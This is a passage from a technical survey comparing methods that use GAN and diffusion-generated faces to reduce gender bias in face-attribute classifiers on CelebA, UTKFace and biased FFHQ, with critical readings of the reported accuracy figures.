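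The stronger argument for CAT is that it lowered average precision by 2.1 points from the baseline, whereas resampling lowered it by 5.9. For blond hair, average precision was 92.0 for the baseline, 87.0 with resampling and 92.1 with CAT. The generated faces apparently let the classifier train on balanced groups without discarding as many photographs or repeating the same few. The pattern was similar for four other attributes, including straight hair. CAT reduced their average gap from 11.4 to 5.5 points and lowered average precision by 1.3 points, while resampling reduced the gap to 6.9 points and lowered average precision by 7.7.

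CAT's average doesn't show some of its losses. Average precision for "big nose", where the gap shrank most, fell from 71.2 to 66.5. Li and Abd-Almageed give only the gap for this comparison, not the two miss rates behind it, so part of the improvement may come from missing more men with big noses rather than missing fewer women with them. Their measure of bias amplification also suggests some overcorrection. It is positive if a classifier exaggerates the link between gender and an attribute, and negative if it understates the link. It fell from 1.31 to −3.60 with CAT and to −4.11 with resampling.

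### Where the biased photographs set the limit

Blond men, the standard example, show how little a change in proportions can achieve. Suppose 15% of the 160,000 pairs are labeled "blond", about the same share as in CelebA. Adding the pairs would raise the blond share of men from 2.0% to 11.1% and lower that of women from 24.2% to 18.4%. Blond hair would go from being twelve times as common among women as among men to less than twice as common. Yet Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the miss-rate gap for blond hair shrank by only 1.04 points.

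The latent direction for blond hair helps to explain this. Used as a detector, it reached an average precision of 82.7 for women but only 19.8 for men. Some of that difference arises because blond men are rarer, and average precision tends to be lower for rare attributes. But the direction also often fails to pick out blond men, so it is unlikely to produce convincing images of them.

The pairs did better in Li and Abd-Almageed's comparison, where the gap for blond hair fell by 7.2 points. Their baseline already had equal numbers of women and men, so the two results are hard to compare. Both results show that the method can help with blond hair, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the set-up.

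Adding generated images can widen the gap when the training data is strongly skewed. When 90% of the training faces with the target attribute belonged to one gender, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the gap grew from 31.3 to 32.9 points. At high skew, domain-independent training, which adds no images, worked better than their method.

#### Biased directions

Zhang and colleagues identified one cause in 2024. If most smiling faces in the training data are women's, the direction fitted to "smiling" also contains some femininity. They proved that, in an idealised latent space, biased data always produce a biased direction.

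The formula for matching pairs can't correct this, because it preserves a target score that is itself contaminated by gender. In the worked example, with positive gender scores for women, suppose that real hair colour depends only on the second coordinate. The 0.6 in w_t is then entirely contamination. A woman at (1, −0.5) is not blond, but her partner at (−1, 1) is a blond man. If the classifier correctly labels her "not blond", he wrongly receives the same label.

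Zhang and colleagues used the contamination in a method called DiGA. They fit the target direction twice, with different settings, so that the two versions contain different amounts of the bias attribute. Subtracting one from the other in the right proportion cancels the target and leaves a direction that changes only the bias attribute. This requires no gender labels. To find the proportion, they edited 100 photographs and used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, to check that the smiles had not changed.

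DiGA then shifts each training face along the new direction by random amounts and trains a network to produce the same description for every version of a face. A simple classifier trained on these descriptions makes the final prediction. The test used 20,000 CelebA photographs, 90% of which followed the correlation between smiling and gender. Worst-group accuracy for smiling rose from 70.1% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 88.2% to 88.4%. For blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose only from 73.3% to 74.5%.

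#### Faces that the generator leaves out

A GAN may also fail to reproduce the rare faces in its training set. Yu and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on 30,000 CelebA photographs and measured recall, roughly the share of real faces that resemble something the generator makes. Recall was 0.730 over all faces, 0.582 for faces with glasses (6% of the photographs) and 0.461 for bald people (2%). The group figures come from smaller samples, so the comparison with 0.730 is approximate. But across CelebA's 40 attributes, coverage was clearly worse for attributes that were rarer or more varied in appearance.

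A GAN can leave out rare faces because its generator is trained to make images that look real, and it can do that with common faces alone. Yu and colleagues added a second objective that finds the closest generated face for every photograph in a chosen group and reduces the difference between the two. Recall for bald people rose to 0.842, and to 0.810 on photographs that the generator had not trained on. Much of the omission therefore comes from ordinary GAN training, and developers can correct it.

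Faces generated by a GAN trained on the same photographs cannot add variety that the photographs lack. Li and Abd-Almageed concede that the information in the original dataset is fixed and limits accuracy. One of their experiments on classifying sex is consistent with this. CelebA has 26,248 more training photographs of women than of men. Two measures of bias fell quickly as generated faces of men filled that gap, then levelled off as more faces of both sexes were added.

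Recombining features can still produce many examples of a rare kind of face. Shen and colleagues could make as many faces with glasses as they liked, although their GAN rarely produced them unprompted. CelebA's training set has 1,387 photographs of blond men, but these may show as few as 70 different men, because the full collection averages about 20 images per person (202,599 images of 10,177 people). A GAN can put the women's blond hair on thousands of other male faces, but it can learn blond beards and receding blond hair only from those few men.

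## Making the missing faces with text-to-image models

Stable Diffusion and similar text-to-image models learned from a vast collection of captioned web pictures, which includes many blond men who never appeared in CelebA. Anyone can use a written prompt to generate new faces of blond men. Adding these faces to the classifier's training set brings in outside information, much as adding photographs from FFHQ would. Each face also comes with a label, since the prompt describes what it should show.

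The drawback is also similar to FFHQ's. Web pictures differ from CelebA's in lighting, framing and style, and so do the faces produced by a generator trained on them. The methods below differ mainly in how they reduce this mismatch and how much variety they lose by doing so.

### From noise to a face

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, an algorithm takes a captioned picture, compresses it into a small grid of numbers z, and mixes in random noise ε. A network then estimates the noise from the noisy grid z_t, the noise level t and the caption c. Training lowers the average of

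‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²,

which is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each of perhaps 50 steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. It then expands the grid into an image. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. The user can also write a negative prompt listing what to leave out of the picture.

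### Four ways to make a blond man

Basu and colleagues compared four ways of generating faces for each group, all with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022.

The simplest method is a plain prompt, such as "photo of a male person with blond hair". For faces without blond hair, the prompt left out the hair colour and the negative prompt included "blond hair". This requires no photographs from CelebA.

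The other three methods fine-tune the generator, which means continuing its training on photographs from one group so that its output looks more like them. Changing every weight would take a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a layer's weights W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 768 × 768 entries, B could be 768 × 16 and A 16 × 768, so training adjusts 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. Basu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune one generator per group, each on as many photographs as the smallest group contains, which is 1,387 for CelebA and 103 for UTKFace.

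DreamBooth teaches an image generator one particular thing, such as somebody's dog, from three to five pictures. It ties the thing to a made-up word, so "photo of a V dog" produces that dog. Here the generator was taught groups of people instead, from 100 photographs per group. The prompt for blond men became "photo of a V person with blond hair", where V has to represent everything else these men share, including being men.

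But photographs of blond men vary much more than pictures of one dog, so the fourth method sorts each group's photographs into clusters of similar faces and trains a separate DreamBooth model on each cluster. It used 20 clusters for each of CelebA's four groups, or 80 models in total, and five for each of UTKFace's groups. Some of the clusters of blond women consisted of older women, athletes or women with retro hairstyles.

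### Keeping the best 75%

Each method produced 5,000 images per group, and a filter discarded the worst quarter. The filter uses CLIP, which turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers and so can measure how similar they are. An image's score is

α × (similarity to the text "photo of a …") + (1 − α) × (similarity to the group's average real photograph),

with α = 0.5. The text names only the target attribute. If the generator made a blond woman when the prompt asked for a blond man, the first term would not catch the mistake, and only the second might.

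When images were chosen at random instead of by the filter, the cluster method's worst-group accuracy fell from 84.1% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 76.0% to 73.0% on UTKFace, and from 88.1% to 84.9% on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. But keeping all the generated bird images, with no filter, also gave 88.1%. A random selection should not do much worse than the full set it comes from, so some of the filter's apparent benefit is probably chance.

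Filtering can also hurt results. On UTKFace, ranking the images only by their similarity to the group's average photograph gave 68.8%, worse than choosing at random. The images closest to the average are probably also the most similar to one another.

### Gains on hair colour, losses on gender

Basu and colleagues trained each classifier on the generated images and then adjusted only its final layer on real images. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in per cent and one measure of how closely the generated blond men match the real ones.

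| | CelebA, blond hair | FID, blond men | UTKFace, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8 | – | 74.3 |
| Plain prompt | 76.4 | 92.5 | 62.0 |
| LoRA per group | 82.3 | not measured | 68.6 |
| DreamBooth per group | 82.1 | 58.5 | 57.9 |
| DreamBooth per cluster | 84.1 | 46.9 | 76.0 |

On CelebA, plain prompts already account for most of the improvement. The classifier trained on images generated from these prompts scored 78.3% on its worst group before the adjustment on real photographs. At that point, it had seen no CelebA photographs and the generator had not been fine-tuned on any, so the outside information was clearly useful.

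However, the 47.8% baseline is weak. Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% with well-tuned ordinary training, which is better than plain prompts and only 4.4 points below the best of the four methods.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, helps to explain why fine-tuning added another six to eight points. To compute it, a network trained to recognise objects turns every real and generated image into a list of numbers. FID compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the two sets:

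FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½).

If each image were described by a single number, this would reduce to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The FID is then 1 + 1 = 2, half because the generated images differ on average from the real ones and half because they vary too little. A generator that made the same convincing blond man every time would score badly because its images wouldn't vary.

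A lower FID is better, and among the three methods with an FID on CelebA, those with lower scores were also more accurate. With plain prompts, the mismatch was worst for faces that are not blond, with an FID of 128.6 for women and 133.5 for men. Clusters reduced these figures to 58.7 and 56.5. Three methods on one collection are weak evidence for a rule, but the result is what one would expect if mismatch were the problem.

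On UTKFace, three of the four methods lowered worst-group accuracy: plain prompts by 12.3 points, LoRA by 5.7 and one DreamBooth model per group by 16.4. The fourth, clusters, raised it by 1.7 points, hardly more than the standard deviation of 1.2 across three runs. A developer who had seen only the CelebA results would have expected all four to help.

Basu and colleagues report no FID for UTKFace, but they inspected the images and found that a single DreamBooth model generated girls with a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds, while the cluster models generated more varied ones. Splitting the group may not be the only reason for the difference, since the cluster models together appear to have trained on far more than 100 photographs per group. The training procedure probably increased the harm that poor images did to the classifier. If only the final layer adjusts to real photographs,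 the classifier can't learn new visual features from them to replace the ones it learned from poor images.

### More images or more varied prompts

Making more images is easy once the generator is ready, but it barely changed worst-group accuracy when Basu and colleagues added between 5,000 and 20,000 generated pictures to the bird images. Accuracy stayed between 88.2% and 89.3% with one DreamBooth model per group, and between 87.8% and 88.8% with clusters. Basu and colleagues describe the picture counts as totals, though the result for 5,000 matches one they obtained with 5,000 per group.

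Experiments with faces had a similar result. *AIM-Fair* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a smile classifier on 20,000 biased CelebA photographs, then corrected it with generated faces. Worst-group accuracy was 80.8% with 10,000 generated faces, 84.2% with 20,000, 81.3% with 30,000 and 83.4% with 40,000, so using more than 20,000 brought no further gain.

The wording of the prompts mattered much more. In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained smile classifiers on generated images alone and tested them on real photographs. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, also from 2022, and had the language model GPT-4 write detailed prompts that varied the facial features, hair, eyes and head angle.

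| Prompts | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| 25 detailed prompts | 81.9% | 69.7% |
| 50 detailed prompts | 82.7% | 72.2% |
| 50 detailed prompts with head poses | 86.0% | 78.5% |

Smiling men were the worst group with the plain prompt. A short prompt tends to produce the same stereotyped face repeatedly, and more copies of it help the classifier little. This may also have limited the plain-prompt results of Basu and colleagues, whose prompts were about as short. They did not try detailed prompts, which might have closed some of the gap to fine-tuning without training 80 models.

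### Correcting a classifier without gender labels

LoRA and DreamBooth, as Basu and colleagues used them, require someone to sort the real photographs by gender first. AIM-Fair avoids this step. It first trains a classifier on the biased photographs in the ordinary way, then continues training it on generated faces whose gender and expression the prompts specify.

A classifier trained on generated images may adapt to their look and get worse on photographs. In AIM-Fair, Zhao and colleagues therefore update only some of the classifier's weights. They generate one balanced set of faces and one skewed like the photographs. For the weights of each layer, they compute the gradient, the change that training would make, on the photographs (g_R), the skewed generated set (g_S1) and the balanced set (g_S2). A large |g_R − g_S1| means the weights are sensitive to the difference between photographs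 and generated images, and a large |g_S1 − g_S2| means they are sensitive to the bias. AIM-Fair updates the weights for which the first difference is small and the second is large.

For smiling, worst-group accuracy rose from 71.5% to 84.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 89.7% to 89.0%. Updating every weight gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.7%, so choosing which weights to update contributed only 1.5 points of the gain. This small difference is unsurprising because the best setting still updated about 88% of the weights.

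Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, fine-tune the generator without gender labels. They use CLIP to cluster blond and non-blond photographs separately and find that the clusters nearly always divide women from men. A single Stable Diffusion 1.5 model then learns a made-up word for each cluster and generates more images for the rare clusters than for the common ones.

Their experiments on CelebA also separate the effect of generating images from that of choosing which ones to generate. Ordinary training reached 44.6% accuracy on the worst group. Adding images from unmodified Stable Diffusion, with prompts that specified hair colour but not gender, gave 44.1%. The generator had the outside information, but the prompts did not specify the missing faces. Generating the same number of images for the rare clusters raised accuracy to 49.8%.

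Retraining the final layer on a small balanced set of generated images helped much more, bringing the full method's worst-group accuracy to 85.7%. Even for a classifier that had trained only on the original photographs, retraining on 564 generated images raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 82.6%. The full method did slightly better than the 84.1% that Basu and colleagues reached with gender labels, but its overall accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%.

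### Editing real photographs

A developer can make an image of a blond man by editing a photograph of a blond woman, rather than generating it from scratch. The pose, background and lighting then stay roughly the same, which removes much of the mismatch.

DiGA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, works this way. It edits photographs with a StyleGAN2 trained on the biased photographs, rather than with a text-to-image model, and a second network finds the latent vector for each photograph. DiGA therefore adds no outside faces. The same generator produces all the shifted versions of a photograph, so the classifier can't use traces of generation to tell them apart.

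The edited pictures also let people see what the bias is. In one test, three quarters of the smiling faces belonged to young women and three quarters of the non-smiling faces to older men. Editing a face along the direction that DiGA found visibly changed both gender and age. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.4% with ordinary training to 75.8% with DiGA. Training the GAN on a random tenth of the photographs reduced the final accuracy very little.

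Zhao and colleagues report that AIM-Fair clearly outperforms DiGA. But they took DiGA's results from the original paper, and their own runs of ordinary training gave different results from those of Zhang and colleagues. The table therefore shows each method beside the baseline from its own paper, again as worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Target and bias attribute | Ordinary training (Zhang) | DiGA | Ordinary training (Zhao) | AIM-Fair |
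|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, gender | 70.1 | 81.9 | 71.5 | 84.2 |
| Smiling, "young" | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| "Young", gender | 42.0 | 51.3 | not reported | 54.9 |
| Gender, ethnicity (UTKFace) | 83.5 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 84.3 |

In the second row, ordinary training as Zhao and colleagues ran it already matches DiGA. The two methods improved on their own baselines by similar amounts, with gains of 11.8 and 12.7 points in the first row, 7.0 and 9.1 in the second, and 5.5 and 4.7 in the last. For smiling, at least, the outside information in Stable Diffusion seems to have added little to what a GAN could learn from the biased photographs.

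Text-to-image models may have more of an advantage with blond hair. DiGA raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.2 points, while every text-to-image method in Basu and colleagues' comparison raised it by more than 28. Basu and colleagues had a much lower baseline and a much larger training set, so the two figures are far from comparable. Still, it makes sense that outside information would help most with faces that the original photographs barely contain, such as blond men. CelebA has plenty of smiling men for a GAN to learn from, even if a biased sample includes few of them.

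Text-guided editors combine both approaches, since they start from a real photograph and draw on what they learned from outside pictures. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) first uses a vision-language model, which describes pictures in words, to list keywords for every training image. Among the keywords that are more common in one class than in the others, it then looks for the one with the highest mutual information with the class, H(Z) − H(Z | W), which is the amount by which knowing whether the keyword W is present or absent reduces uncertainty about the class Z.

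If a dataset has 1,000 young and 1,000 old faces, and the keyword "woman" applies to 990 of the young and 10 of the old, knowing whether the keyword applies removes 0.92 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a face is young or old. If "snow" applies to only one photograph, of a young person, it occurs only with the young class but removes just 0.0005 bits. The method therefore picks "woman" as the bias attribute for "young", as it did on BFFHQ, the biased subset of FFHQ.

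An editing model then follows plain English instructions to turn a young woman into a young man, who keeps the label "young", and separately into an old woman, who gets the label "old". Both results go against the original correlation, and Seo and colleagues add them to the training set beside the original. If nearly all the originals are bias-aligned, about two thirds of the enlarged set is bias-conflicting, so the correlation between age and gender is reversed but weaker. The method also works when the original training set has no bias-conflicting photographs.

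### Newer generators

The Stable Diffusion results come from versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, all released in 2022, even in research from 2026. Later generators follow prompts more closely and make more realistic pictures, so plain prompts may well work better now than they did for Basu and colleagues. These improvements don't necessarily make the generated people more varied.

Karpukhin and colleagues tested this with Flux.2, a generator from 2025. They made 1,000 faces with a generic prompt and 1,000 with prompts that cycled through ages, races and genders. On the divergence measure where FFHQ scored 0.449 and zero means perfectly even groups, the generic prompt scored 0.891 and the balanced prompts 0.101. Asking for each group therefore made the groups much more even, but the faces became more alike. The average distance from each face to its closest match, measured by a face recognition network,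 fell from 0.257 to 0.201, on a scale where 0 means the same face and 1 an unrelated one.

Their alternative is to choose the person before making the picture. They trained a model on about 50,000 real faces from FFHQ and two other collections. It produces a list of numbers describing a new face of a given age, race and gender. A second model draws that face, and generators including Flux.2 place it in different scenes. The average distance to the closest match was 0.751, more than three times the average for the balanced prompts.

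They also used these faces to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, to recognise gender, race and age. On close-up faces, average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 79.7%, and the average gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 17.6 to 13.8 points. On the high-resolution scenes, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 70.0%. Every test image came from the same kind of generator as the training images, though, and Karpukhin and colleagues warn that the benefit could be smaller on real photographs because the generated images still differ from them. A developer who wants to recognise blond men in photographs would have to measure this first.

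## What the biased FFHQ benchmark shows

Developers generate faces when they cannot find enough real photographs, so they usually cannot check how much the real photographs would have helped. Biased FFHQ (BFFHQ) makes this check possible because its makers had plenty of the missing faces and deliberately left most of them out of the training set. Researchers can put real faces back, measure how much accuracy rises, and compare that with the gain from generated faces.

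### An artificial gap

Kim, Lee and Choo introduced BFFHQ in *BiaSwap* (2021). The target attribute is age and the bias attribute is gender. Faces aged 10 to 29 count as young and faces aged 40 to 59 as old. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe the usual version in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*. The training set in that version has 19,104 bias-aligned images (young women and old men) and only 96 bias-conflicting ones (young men and old women), a bias ratio of 99.5%.

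This correlation is far stronger than the one between blond hair and gender in CelebA, where the bias ratio is 55%. BFFHQ also omits everyone in their thirties, whose faces are probably the hardest to sort into young and old. It covers only one pair of attributes, with age as the target and gender as the correlated attribute. This order is likely to do more harm than the reverse, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found gender easier to learn than "young" on CelebA. Results on BFFHQ may not carry over to hair colour or smiling.

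The labels are another weak point. Lee and colleagues took age and gender from a set of facial information that also covers head pose and emotion, which fits one of the unofficial label sets that Harvey mentions. They don't say whether people or software assigned the labels. Even if only 1% of the supposedly aligned images had the wrong gender label, that would add about 190 conflicting images to the training set, which is twice the official number.

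### Scoring only the conflicting images

The test set has 500 aligned images and 500 conflicting ones, which show young men and old women. Kim and colleagues used ordinary training on a version with 1% conflicting images, and the classifier scored 98.60% on aligned test images and 51.03% on conflicting ones. The average of about 75% obscures the classifier's failure on about half of the conflicting images.

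A biased classifier can get the aligned half right from gender alone, which inflates its total score, so the 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues and many later papers score only the conflicting half. A classifier can score 51% on the conflicting half and 98.60% on the aligned half if it relies on age for some faces and gender for others.

The names of the test sets can be misleading. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) call their test set "unbiased", but according to their supplement, they removed the aligned images from the BFFHQ test set.

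### What real photographs of the missing groups add

For comparison, that 2022 paper also reports results for the same type of network, a ResNet-18, trained on four versions of BFFHQ. Each version had 19,200 photographs, so additional conflicting images replaced aligned ones.

| Conflicting training images | Share of the training set | Accuracy on conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.5% | 55.64% |
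| 192 | 1% | 60.96% |
| 384 | 2% | 69.00% |
| 960 | 5% | 82.88% |

Swapping in 864 real photographs raised accuracy by 27 points, even though 95% of the training images still followed the correlation. The accuracy figures themselves are somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues report each network's best test accuracy at any point during training. But they did this for all four versions, so it is unlikely to explain the rise.

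The extra photographs weakened the correlation and added new faces. An experiment in the 2021 paper separates these two effects, using coloured digits instead of faces. Lee and colleagues drew the conflicting images from a pool of either 491 or 2,449, and separately varied how many appeared in each training batch of 256 images. The table gives the accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated.

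| | 2 conflicting images per batch | 128 conflicting images per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of 491 | 49.91% | 67.19% |
| Pool of 2,449 | 77.97% | 83.77% |

The network did better when it saw a varied set of conflicting images only rarely than when it saw a small set constantly. The same was true on a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles with added distortions such as blur. If faces behave similarly, much of the rise on BFFHQ came from the variety of the 960 faces, and a generator that made near-copies of a few young men would miss most of that rise.

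The 27-point gain is a best case for adding photographs from a different collection. Every face put back into the training set came from FFHQ and had the same cropping, image quality and source of labels as the other training images and the test images. Adding FFHQ photographs to CelebA would introduce mismatches in these, so the gain would probably be smaller.

### Three ways to generate the missing faces

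BiaSwap, A2 and DiffuBias all add generated faces to BFFHQ's training set. None of them uses gender labels, so each first finds the conflicting images by training a classifier to be as biased as possible and identifying the images it gets wrong.

The biased classifier uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label and q is usually 0.7. This loss multiplies each image's influence on training by p^q, relative to ordinary cross-entropy. An image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, but one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Training therefore concentrates on the easy images, which in BFFHQ are the young women and old men.

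#### BiaSwap

BiaSwap transfers gender cues from one photograph to another:

1. It scores each training image by the difference between correctness (1 or 0) and the biased classifier's confidence. A correct answer with 95% confidence scores 0.05, and a wrong one with 95% confidence scores 0.95. Images with above-average scores count as conflicting.
2. It computes a heat map of the regions that the biased classifier relied on in each photograph.
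3. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to split each face into a "content" code and a "style" code.
4. It combines the content of an aligned image with the style of a conflicting one. During training, a second network compares small patches of the result with patches of the conflicting image, mostly from the hot regions, so that the swapped style carries the cues for gender.
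5. It adds the new images to the originals and trains a fresh classifier in the ordinary way.

In one example, a young woman with sunglasses and a smile became a young man who kept both.

With 1% conflicting images in the training set, BiaSwap raised accuracy on the conflicting test images from 51.03% to 58.87%, and on the aligned ones from 98.60% to 99.13%. The 7.8-point gain on conflicting images is close to the yardstick of 8.0 points for going from 192 to 384 real conflicting photographs. This suggests that BiaSwap's images helped about as much as 190 more real ones would have, though the comparison is rough because the two studies had different baselines.

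Sorting errors in step 1 may have limited BiaSwap's results. Kim and colleagues report a precision of 65.52% and a recall of 70.62% for the sorting, but these are averages over the aligned and conflicting categories, and the aligned category is easy because it makes up 99% of the images. The averages imply that only about 30% of the images BiaSwap sorted as conflicting were actually conflicting, and that it found about 40% of the conflicting images.

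Adding images with random artistic textures lowered accuracy on the full test set from 74.86% to 69.86%, whereas BiaSwap raised it to 78.98%. Extra images helped only if they changed the attribute that caused the bias.

#### A2

*A2* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a GAN to translate aligned faces into conflicting ones. It first selects the few images on which a biased classifier has the highest loss. On BFFHQ, 60% of these were conflicting. It then trains a StyleGAN2 on the biased dataset and adapts a copy to the selected images.

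Such a small set could easily make the copy produce only the same few faces. To prevent this, an extra penalty keeps the similarities between generated faces as they were in the original GAN, so two random vectors that gave very different faces in the original should also do so in the copy. Finally, for each aligned photograph, A2 finds the latent vector from which the original GAN reproduces it and feeds that vector to the copy. A young woman should come out as a young man, with the label "young" unchanged.

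With 96 conflicting images in the training set, A2 raised accuracy on the conflicting test images from 50.80% to 56.73% and lowered accuracy on the aligned ones from 99.40% to 98.93%. By the yardstick, adding another 96 real photographs would raise accuracy on the conflicting images by 5.3 points. A2 translates every aligned image, so adding about 19,000 generated faces improved accuracy roughly as much as adding a hundred real ones would.

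In a harder test with only one conflicting image per class, accuracy on the conflicting test images rose from 39.87% to 47.87%, but accuracy on the aligned ones fell from 99.33% to 87.73%. With only one example per class to adapt to, the generator produced faces that showed signs of copying that example's features.

An and colleagues also tested plain cropping and rotation. Accuracy on the conflicting test images rose from 43.93% to 45.67% when they altered only the conflicting images this way, but fell to 42.20% when they altered only the aligned images.

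#### DiffuBias

*Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses ready-made models instead of training a generator. Its method, DiffuBias, takes the 100 images with the highest loss and has a vision-language model write three captions for each. A filter keeps the captions that contain one of the most frequent words, and a text-to-image diffusion model generates new faces from them. Generating about as many faces as there were aligned images took 3 hours, while training and running A2 took more than 35.

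The captions are a weakness. Of the three published examples from BFFHQ, one describes "a young woman", the common combination, and the other two don't mention age. Ko and colleagues also show generated faces that don't match their labels, and suggest that the biased classifier had picked the wrong images. The training set has 96 conflicting images, so at least four of the 100 picked must be wrong. Removing the filter made little difference at that ratio (78.94% without it, 78.88% with it).

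The DiffuBias results table shows a rise from 55.64% to 78.88% with 0.5% conflicting images, and from 82.88% to 88.31% with 5%. The 23-point gain at 0.5% would put DiffuBias far ahead of BiaSwap and A2, but the table appears to mix test sets. All four of its figures for ordinary training match those in the 2022 paper by Lee and colleagues, which cover conflicting images only. Its figure for A2 at 0.5%, 77.83%, is exactly the mean of A2's scores on aligned and conflicting images, so it covers the full test set.

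The DiffuBias scores could be for either set. If they are for the full set, the fair baseline at 0.5% is about 77.5%, assuming 99.4% on the aligned half, and the gain shrinks to 1.4 points. At 5%, ordinary training would then score about 91%, which is higher than DiffuBias.

### Generating more of the common faces

*Diffusing DeBias* takes the opposite approach. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) generate more images of young women and old men, and use them only to train a helper model that exposes the bias.

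Helpers of this kind are common in methods that add no images. The helper learns the bias, and the main classifier then gives more weight to the photographs that the helper gets wrong. But a helper trained on the real photographs soon memorises the few conflicting ones and stops getting them wrong. Lee and colleagues (2022) showed how much this lowers accuracy. They removed 80% of the conflicting photographs from the helper's training set but left the main classifier's unchanged, and accuracy rose from 62.10% to 79.36% on the version with 1% conflicting images.

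Without gender labels, nobody knows which photographs to remove. Ciranni and colleagues avoid the problem by training the helper only on generated faces. They train a diffusion model on BFFHQ, with "young" or "old" in place of a written prompt, and generate 1,000 faces of each. Since 99.5% of the training images are aligned, nearly all the generated ones are too. Once trained, the helper judges the real training photographs.

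Its judgements feed into one of two procedures. The first marks a photograph as conflicting if the helper misclassifies it with a loss well above average, then uses GroupDRO to steer training towards the group with the highest loss. The second gives each photograph the weight

r = L_helper / (L_helper + L_main),

where the two terms are the helper's and the main classifier's losses on that photograph. If a young man has a helper loss of 3 and a main loss of 1, his weight is 0.75. A young woman with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1.

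The helper separates aligned from conflicting photographs with 96% accuracy, which is lower than the 99.5% it would get by calling every photograph aligned. An error rate of 4% means about 770 mistakes in a training set with only 96 conflicting images. This is why the first procedure also requires a high loss. Without that requirement, accuracy on the conflicting test images was 71.40% instead of 74.67%.

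In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on BFFHQ and other biased collections and found that the settings used to generate images could also increase or reduce the models' bias without retraining. Settings that increase bias are useful when the model serves as a helper, but generating images to fill a gap requires settings that reduce it.

Only the results for A2 and the two versions of Diffusing DeBias can go in the same table, because all three use a ResNet-18, the same bias ratio (99.5%) and only the conflicting test images.

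| | Ordinary training | With the method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 50.80% | 56.73% | 5.9 |
| Diffusing DeBias, GroupDRO | 60.13% | 74.67% | 14.5 |
| Diffusing DeBias, weights | 60.13% | 70.93% | 10.8 |

The largest gain came from a method that put no generated faces into the main classifier's training set. That gain, 14.5 points, is slightly more than the gain from quadrupling the real conflicting photographs from 96 to 384. However, it came with lower accuracy on the aligned half of the test set. The GroupDRO version averaged 81.27% over the full test set, which implies about 88% on the aligned half, while the weighted version kept about 95% there.

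For the same training set and type of network, ordinary training scored 50.80%, 55.64%, 56.87% and 60.13% in four papers, a spread wider than A2's gain. A2's final 56.73% is no better than the 56.87% that Lee and colleagues reached in 2021 with ordinary training. BiaSwap's 58.87% is below the 60.96% in the yardstick for ordinary training with the same share of conflicting images. Both methods improved on their own baselines, but neither result shows that generated faces would still help a classifier that scored higher with ordinary training.

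## Training on real and generated images together or in turn

BiaSwap and A2 mix generated faces with the photographs, but this brought only modest gains on BFFHQ. One possible reason is that a network trained on the mix can often distinguish generated faces from photographs and can use the difference to predict the label.

### A shortcut through the source

Suppose the training set of a smile classifier has real photographs of 900 smiling men, 100 smiling women, 100 unsmiling men and 900 unsmiling women. A developer has 1,600 generated faces to add. The developer could add 800 smiling women and 800 unsmiling men, so that every group has 900 images, or add a balanced set with 400 faces for each of the four groups. The table gives the share of people who smile in each part of the combined set.

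| | Real women | Real men | Generated women | Generated men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the gaps | 10% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Adding a balanced set | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

After the gaps are filled, half of the women and half of the men smile, so gender alone no longer predicts the label. But every generated woman smiles, while only 10% of the real women do. A classifier that labels real men and generated women as smiling, and everyone else as not smiling, gets 3,400 of the 3,600 training images (94%) right without using the mouth. On new photographs, which are all real, the same rule labels every man as smiling and every woman as not smiling. This is a source shortcut, in which the classifier uses signs of where an image came from to guess the label.

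In the balanced set of generated faces, gender does not predict expression, but it still correctly predicts the expression of 90% of real faces. A network that can tell photographs from generated images can therefore lower its loss by relying on gender only for photographs, which are the images it will have to classify later.

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that if one gender is more common among the smiling real faces and the other among the unsmiling ones, no choice of added generated images can make the label independent of gender and source (real or generated) together. Formally, P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y) for every possible combined set, where Y is the label, B is the bias attribute (here, gender) and G is the source.

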